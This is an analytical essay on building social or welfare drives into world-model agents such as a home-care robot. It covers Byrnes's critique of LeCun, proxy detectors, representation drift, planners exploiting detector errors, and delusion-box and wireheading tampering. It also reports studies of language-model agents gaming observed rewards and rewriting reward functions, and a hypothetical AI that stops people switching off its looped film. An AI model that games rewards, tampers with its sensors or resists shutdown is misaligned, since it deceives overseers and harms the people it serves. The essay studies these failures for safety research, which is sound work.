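A latent state is a long list of numbers, none of which is labelled "welfare". The usual remedy is to have people rate clips and train a detector to predict their ratings. In his critique of LeCun, Byrnes imagined a detector that takes in video frames, but a commenter pointed out that LeCun's cost module receives latent states instead. Byrnes accepted that a detector trained on latent states might generalise somewhat better. However, he thought the labelling could become much harder, because a latent state may also contain the way the agent is currently representing a scene. If a person feels physically good but is distressed, the right label depends on which of these the latent state mainly represents, and a rater can't see that.

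A detector can agree closely with the raters and still measure something other than whether the resident is well. Suppose raters correctly label 1,000 clips, 500 showing a resident who is well and 500 showing one who isn't. The resident smiles in 480 of the first group and 20 of the second. A detector that responds only to smiles agrees with the raters on 960 clips, or 96%. If the raters instead judge mainly by smiles, agreement will be even higher.

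Designers could try to learn the drive from ordinary human behaviour. Another commenter, Peter McCluskey, suggested training a network on videos that show realistic body language, then asking it how a person would feel in a given situation. Byrnes replied that a network trained only to predict the next frame can't answer questions. Another suggestion was to train a small classifier on the network's internal features, using a modest number of videos with known feelings. Byrnes didn't object, but regarded this as standard practice that leaves the hard problem unsolved. The classifier would probably reduce the number of labels needed and help the detector tell a polite smile from a happy one. However, somebody still has to label the feelings in the videos, and a resident who hides distress from visitors will also hide it from the camera.

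In *H-JEPA might be technically alignable in a modified form* (2023), a reply to Byrnes, Roman Leventov mentions giving AI systems data from brain implants so that they could infer unhappiness more directly, but suspects that this access could be more dangerous than useful. Designers would still have to match brain activity to welfare, as they would any other signal.

### Asking people for their reasons

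A person comparing two clips can also explain what is wrong with one of them. Kazantzidis, Norman and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Safe Agent Behaviour from Human Preferences and Justifications via World Models*, tested this with a simulated racing car that should stay off the grass. The car received no reward from the environment. Their method, DROPJ, has four steps:

1. A world model learns from 600 recorded drives.
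2. A person drives inside the world model for about five minutes, sometimes going onto the grass on purpose. This puts no real car at risk.
3. The person watches pairs of short clips from these drives and says whether each is safe. If both are safe, the person also says which is better.
4. A reward model learns from the answers, and a planner uses it to drive on the actual track.

The reward model gives each clip a total reward, R₁ or R₂, and predicts that the person will prefer the first clip with probability

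p = 1 / (1 + e^−(R₁ − R₂))

Kazantzidis and colleagues set the target for p at 0.75 when the person simply preferred the first clip, and at 1 when the second clip was unsafe. Training reaches the target of 0.75 when R₁ exceeds R₂ by ln 3, or about 1.1. No finite difference reaches a target of 1, so training keeps pushing the two rewards apart, and safety comes to count for more than speed.

The person answered 500 comparisons in about 66 minutes. The resulting car slowed down for bends and spent significantly less time on the grass than two cars trained on preferences without reasons, but it earned significantly less reward than one of them. A car trained on a second person's labels stayed off the grass completely in its test drives.

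Wrong answers involving an unsafe clip did the most damage. When the researchers corrupted 60% of the answers about pairs of safe clips, the car still kept almost entirely to the road. But the method failed when more than about 15% of the answers involving an unsafe clip were wrong.

The car coped when the researchers recoloured only the road or only the grass, but did much worse when they recoloured both. They think the reward model had learned to associate grey with staying on the road and green with danger. If so, it had learned the wrong pattern, and the error did not show on normal tracks.

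With the same method, a resident at home could mark a clip as worse because they had wanted to be alone, which no camera frame shows. But such judgements would probably be less consistent than judgements about grass in the racing game, which is easy to see. The study's two labellers disagreed on only 6 of the 293 pairs with an unsafe clip that both answered, but on 22 of the 97 pairs where both clips were safe. Judgements about whether someone is well would probably be at least as inconsistent as those on the safe pairs. The world model would also have to generate believable scenes of an unhappy resident, and even in the racing game, faulty images were one reason the labellers skipped some pairs.

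### When the representation moves

A detector that is correct at first can become wrong because the world model keeps learning. Byrnes raised this problem about LeCun's design, in which training changes the latent variables but can't change the intrinsic cost module. He wrote that he was confused about how this was supposed to work.

Suppose a latent state has only two numbers, z₁ for how relaxed the resident is and z₂ for how bright the room is. The detector outputs z₁. Further training then rotates the representation by an angle θ, so that the first number becomes

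z₁′ = z₁ cos θ + z₂ sin θ

The world model can predict exactly as well as before, because its dynamics can rotate along with its encoder, so a purely predictive training objective need not prevent the rotation. If the rotation is one degree a week, then after 30 weeks the detector gives relaxation a weight of 0.87 and brightness a weight of 0.50. After 60 weeks the weights are swapped. After 90 weeks the detector measures only brightness, and the robot has a reason to switch on every lamp at bedtime, although nobody has changed the drive's code. Real drift would be messier, and an encoder could also drop a feature.

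Designers can prevent drift by freezing the encoder, so that the same observations always give the same latent state. The robot can still learn how the flat works, but only in terms of features the encoder already has. If the resident loses their hearing and starts using hand signs, a frozen encoder might never distinguish the signs. In a comment on Byrnes's critique, Leventov instead suggests slowing the learning down by updating the higher levels of the world model only between product versions, perhaps with little change over any five-year period, so that people and their checking tools can keep up. That would suit a robot whose important knowledge is the same in every home, but not one that has to learn what a particular resident's sighs mean.

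The designers can also retrain the detector by passing the original clips through the new encoder and fitting a new detector to the original ratings. This would fully correct for the rotation in the example, but it can't recover a feature the encoder has dropped, and the old clips don't show new situations. If the designers add clips from the robot's life in the flat, the robot's own behaviour starts to shape its drive. For instance, if a resident has learned that smiling makes the robot go away, clips of those smiles will be misleading.

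A detector connected directly to the raw sensors avoids drift because the format of a camera image doesn't change. Many of the inborn signals that Dupoux and colleagues list in animals, such as infants' preference for a face-like pattern, are simple enough to work this way. But a detector this simple can register a face or a raised voice but not whether someone is well. Designers could use the simple detector to keep training a more capable one, much as Byrnes thinks the human brain does. The capable detector would inherit some of the simple one's mistakes, such as treating tears at a good film as distress.

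Retraining on stored clips looks like the most practical choice for a home robot, as long as people decide when to do it and test the new detector before the robot uses it. But retraining fixes only drift, so a detector that responded to smiles before will still do so afterwards.

### Why planners find the errors

Byrnes argues that LeCun's social drives depend on two networks that must both generalise beyond their training data. The social detector must generalise from rated clips to whatever the agent later perceives, and the critic from costs the agent has experienced to the costs of plans it has never tried. Either can fail while the other works. For instance, the detector might correctly score a situation once the agent reaches it, but the agent may have gone there only because the critic had predicted a much better score.

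His example of drugged people thanking their captor is partly a problem with the questions, because even a perfect detector of praise and visible joy might score that scene highly. His other example concerns the detector itself. An AI's social detector responds to films of happy people, although nobody nearby is happy, so the AI starts making its own films. While adjusting the editing software, it discovers that certain textures score far higher than any real scene, and it plays them in a loop. The danger is that the AI now has a reason to stop anyone who wants to switch the film off.

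To show how the critic could fail, Byrnes imagines an AI that can invent new technology and so has options unlike anything in history. If the critic greatly underestimates the cost of one of these options, a search for low-cost plans will tend to select it. The AI would score the plan as a brilliant solution, even though people would call it an exploit.

In both cases the agent's search works like an adversarial attack. Suppose one plan in 10,000 leads to a scene that badly fools the detector. A robot that picked plans at random would rarely encounter such a scene. A planner that compares 9,000 independent plans has a 59% chance of including at least one such plan, and is likely to choose it because its score is inflated.

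Tian, Wen and Li (2026), in *A Plan or an Adversarial Example?*, measured this effect in world models. One test used DINO-WM, a world model with a frozen image encoder, on 148 problems in which an agent had to reach a goal through a door between two rooms. In each round, the planner tried 300 action sequences, kept the 30 with the lowest predicted cost, and sampled new sequences similar to those. It normally ran for 30 rounds. The researchers carried out the current plan after every round to see whether it worked.

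| Rounds of search | Problems solved |
|---|---|
| 11 | 56% |
| 30 | 39% |
| 60 | 28% |

The predicted cost kept falling while the plans got worse. After 30 rounds, the final plan failed on 52% of the problems that an earlier plan had solved. The researchers traced this to faulty training data, in which the stored positions changed only half as much as the images showed. The model therefore underestimated how far an action would move the agent, and the search settled on actions that were too large.

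The model's own predictions barely distinguished failed plans from successful ones. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, the predicted cost scored 0.51 and the best measure of unfamiliarity scored 0.56. Byrnes discusses one remedy, a penalty that keeps the AI close to familiar situations. He sees some promise in it but expects the obvious versions to cripple the AI's ability to learn. Tian and colleagues' results suggest that such a penalty could also miss the worst plans, because their predicted outcomes look ordinary.

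Of 13 combinations of world model, task and planner, seven lost between 14% and 68% of the problems they had solved earlier in the search, while the other six lost at most 8%. On the two-room task, success reached 88% when each search stopped after 10 rounds and the planner replanned once. Kazantzidis and colleagues' planner also ran a limited search, since it only picked the best of a set of random action sequences. Their reward model might have done worse under a stronger search.

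Tian and colleagues' main remedy is a second small network that estimates which actions would connect successive predicted states. The planner then penalises plans whose actions don't match this estimate. After 30 rounds of search, this raised success from 39% to 76%. Penalising disagreement among five predictors gave 61%, and correcting the training data gave 82%.

A social drive has no obvious equivalent. When Byrnes's AI plays its film, the world model may have predicted every frame correctly, and the actions match the result, so the only error is in the score. To catch that error, designers would need a separate measure of how people are doing. They could train several detectors and use the lowest score, but detectors trained on the same clips are likely to share mistakes.

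*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) gives a theoretical reason to expect such errors. It calls a model exploitable if the model ranks one policy above another that is actually better. The paper proves that, when the agent can choose from a continuous range of policies, every model is exploitable unless it ranks all policies correctly or treats them all as equal. Skalse and colleagues had earlier proved the same for rewards. An imperfect welfare detector will therefore rank some policy above one that is better for the resident, though the theorem doesn't determine how large the difference is or whether the robot would ever find the worse policy.

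Two results in the same literature are more encouraging. The 2026 paper derives a planning horizon within which a relaxed form of exploitation can't occur. If a robot has only a finite set of policies, then under mild conditions some imperfect rewards never reverse the ranking of two policies, although designers would still have to find such a reward. Together, these results favour a robot that plans over a short horizon and chooses from a small set of policies.

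Leventov responds to Byrnes by proposing to add an "Altruism Controller" to LeCun's design. It would keep statistics on how much each plan's appeal comes from social drives rather than others, such as saving power or satisfying curiosity. Saving power might normally dominate when the robot plans how to move its arm, but people's happiness should dominate when it plans the day. If a plan for the day depended unusually heavily on curiosity, the controller would have the configurator adjust the actor to produce a more social plan. Leventov would also add parts to the critic that evaluate plans by the standards of human disciplines such as ethics and game theory.

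Byrnes replied that he had no idea what code would do this, even if only one person's opinion of those disciplines mattered. Leventov concedes that the controller could fail or that the robot might be able to tamper with it. The controller does address a real weakness, since curiosity could otherwise outweigh a working social drive, but it wouldn't help when the social drive responds to the wrong thing. For example, almost all the appeal of a film of happy people comes from the social detector, so the controller would rate the plan as highly social.

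### Changing the sensor or the person

A robot can also cause the detector's mistakes. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (2019) distinguishes tampering with the reward function from tampering with its inputs. In one of its hypothetical examples, a self-driving car finds a bug in its GPS receiver that makes it appear to be at its destination, so it stops driving. A robot with a social drive could tamper with the reward function, its inputs or the person. It could rewrite the detector to always give the maximum score, tape a photograph of the smiling resident over the detector's camera, or keep refilling the resident's wine glass.

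Ring and Orseau (2011), in *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, modelled tampering with inputs as a *delusion box*, a device between the world and the agent's senses that the agent can program:

oₜ = d(oₜᵉ)

Here oₜᵉ is the signal from the world at time t, d is the agent's program, and oₜ is what the agent observes. At first, d leaves the signal unchanged, so oₜ = oₜᵉ.

Consider an agent whose observations include a reward between 0 and 1. It gives probability P to the existence of a working box, and expects an average reward of r̄ without using it. Using the box is worth more than P per step, because a working box can always supply a reward of 1. Not using it is worth less than P·r̄ + (1 − P), even if everything goes perfectly in a world with no box. The agent will therefore use the box by the time

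P > 1 / (2 − r̄)

This happens by the time the agent is 91% sure if r̄ is 0.9, or 67% sure if r̄ is 0.5. So a robot whose resident is hard to please would need less evidence before it turned to the photograph.

Ring and Orseau argue that an agent with a goal based on its observations would also use the box, and so would an agent rewarded for correct predictions, since it could feed itself a predictable sequence. An agent that seeks knowledge would not use it consistently, because observations it wrote itself teach it little about the world. Bill Hibbard points out in *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011) that these arguments are not complete proofs.

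Rewriting the detector is the problem with the clearest remedy. Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016), in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, conclude that the ability to self-modify is harmless if and only if the agent foresees the effects of a change and judges them by its current utility function. A robot built this way would use its current detector to score the future after a rewrite, and the rewrite would not raise that score because the resident would be no better off. Metoyer's grid-world agents could gain reward by resetting their needs because their reward was calculated from the needs after the reset. LeCun's immutable cost module would also prevent rewriting, if it is in fact immutable. Neither defence works against the photograph, which leaves the detector unchanged.

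Hibbard addresses false inputs by defining the utility function on the agent's model of the world instead of on its observations. If the robot's world model tracks the resident separately from the camera image, it will predict that putting a photograph on the lens does not change the resident. *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions* accepts that this requires an accurate model, but argues that an agent with an inaccurate one will have simpler failures first, such as drying its hair with a pistol. That seems right for gross errors, but a latent state trained to predict camera images could predict them well and still represent the photograph and a happy resident in much the same way.

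The wine plan gets past all these defences because the resident really is laughing, the sensors work, and the detector is the original one. Only a better definition of being well would count against it.

The best recent evidence on tampering comes from language models. Çağatan and Zhao (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, had models act in small text-based grids and recorded both an *observed reward*, which the agent sees, and a *hidden reward*, which reflects what the designers intended. In one grid, the agent is supposed to water tomato plants, but a bucket can make every plant look watered.

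| Model | Observed reward | Hidden reward |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 13.26 | 3.41 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 10.72 | 3.64 |
| Qwen3-235B-Thinking | 7.78 | 3.78 |
| Qwen3-235B-Instruct | 5.01 | 5.01 |

Nobody had told the models what the task was, so some of this gap may be confusion. Experiments that trained smaller models on the observed reward avoid some of that doubt. They used other grids, including one where the agent should complete laps of a track. Larger versions of these models learned to step back and forth over the same tile, for an observed reward of about 22 and a hidden reward near 0. Before training, the models had done badly on both measures, with no such gap.

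*Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) tested 13 models on tasks with software tools, where possible shortcuts included tampering with the functions that evaluate the work. When models exploited a shortcut, their written reasoning included an explicit rationale in 72% of cases. Some models that almost never exploited shortcuts on standard tasks did so more often on harder versions.

The October 2026 review *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* rates the evidence on reward hacking as only weakly positive. It discusses a 2024 experiment by Denison and colleagues in which models, after artificial training, progressed from simple cheating to rewriting their own reward functions. They rewrote them less than 1% of the time, but further safety training didn't eliminate the behavior. These studies show that agents sometimes take such shortcuts,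 but how often a robot with a social drive would do so is still unknown.

### Letting simulated evolution choose the signals

Designers might avoid writing a social detector. Dupoux and colleagues propose an evolutionary scheme in which an outer loop would select an agent's built-in signals by how well its simulated life goes. This has an advantage for social drives, because a simulated resident can have a welfare variable that the fitness function can read directly but the robot can't. If some simulated residents smile politely when they are exhausted, robots whose signals respond only to smiles will do badly, and the outer loop will favour others. Dupoux and colleagues also suggest making the environments gradually more varied and less predictable, which should expose more false signals.

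But the designers still have to define welfare, because they must write the simulated resident's welfare variable. The outer loop's search could also find signals that exploit mistakes in the simulated residents.

Dupoux, LeCun and Malik also use the term "alignment hacking" for the risk that animals develop behaviours like addiction or self-harm. They write that artificial agents relying on similar proxy signals "may face analogous vulnerabilities". This is an important admission from LeCun, whose 2022 paper relied on an immutable intrinsic cost to prevent a drift towards bad behaviour. An animal can become addicted without any change to its inborn drives if its surroundings start to supply the proxy signal without the benefit that normally comes with it. Leventov makes a similar point about people, whose social drives evolved long before social media.

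### A test for social drives

Experiments on social drives have mostly used simulated people, who can't report how they feel about the agent. Researchers could now run a test with real ones:

1. Train a social detector on rated clips and freeze it.
2. Put a slow robot that can only drive, speak or keep quiet in a test flat with volunteers. Some want company and others want to be left alone. A supervisor can stop the robot at any time.
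3. Make the detector's score the robot's only objective, and vary how hard it searches, from one plan per decision to 10,000. On some evenings, leave the robot in the hall as a comparison. Don't tell the volunteers which setting is in use.
4. Ask the volunteers to rate the evening privately, once at the time and again the next day. Keep these ratings away from the robot and its training data.
5. Compare the detector's score with the ratings at each level of search.

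The score and the ratings correspond to Çağatan and Zhao's observed and hidden rewards, and varying the strength of the search follows Tian and colleagues. Suppose the average score climbs from 5 to 9 as the search gets stronger, while the average rating rises from 6 to 7 and then falls to 4. The designers would know that the detector is usable only with a weak planner. If the ratings are never higher than those from the evenings with the robot in the hall, the drive isn't helping anyone.

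The second rating matters because flattery may work better in the moment than the next morning. Any visitors should give ratings too, since Yang and colleagues found that an assistant could help one person at another's expense. If ratings have a standard deviation of 2 points, about 63 evenings at each of two settings, with a different volunteer each evening, would give an 80% chance of detecting a 1-point difference at the usual 5% significance level.

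Current planners look only seconds ahead, so the test could reveal short-term faults in the robot, such as interrupting, hovering and flattering, but not a plan to make someone dependent on the robot over several months. Even a good result would apply only to searches no stronger than the strongest one tested, so the researchers would have to repeat the test whenever they gave the robot a better planner.
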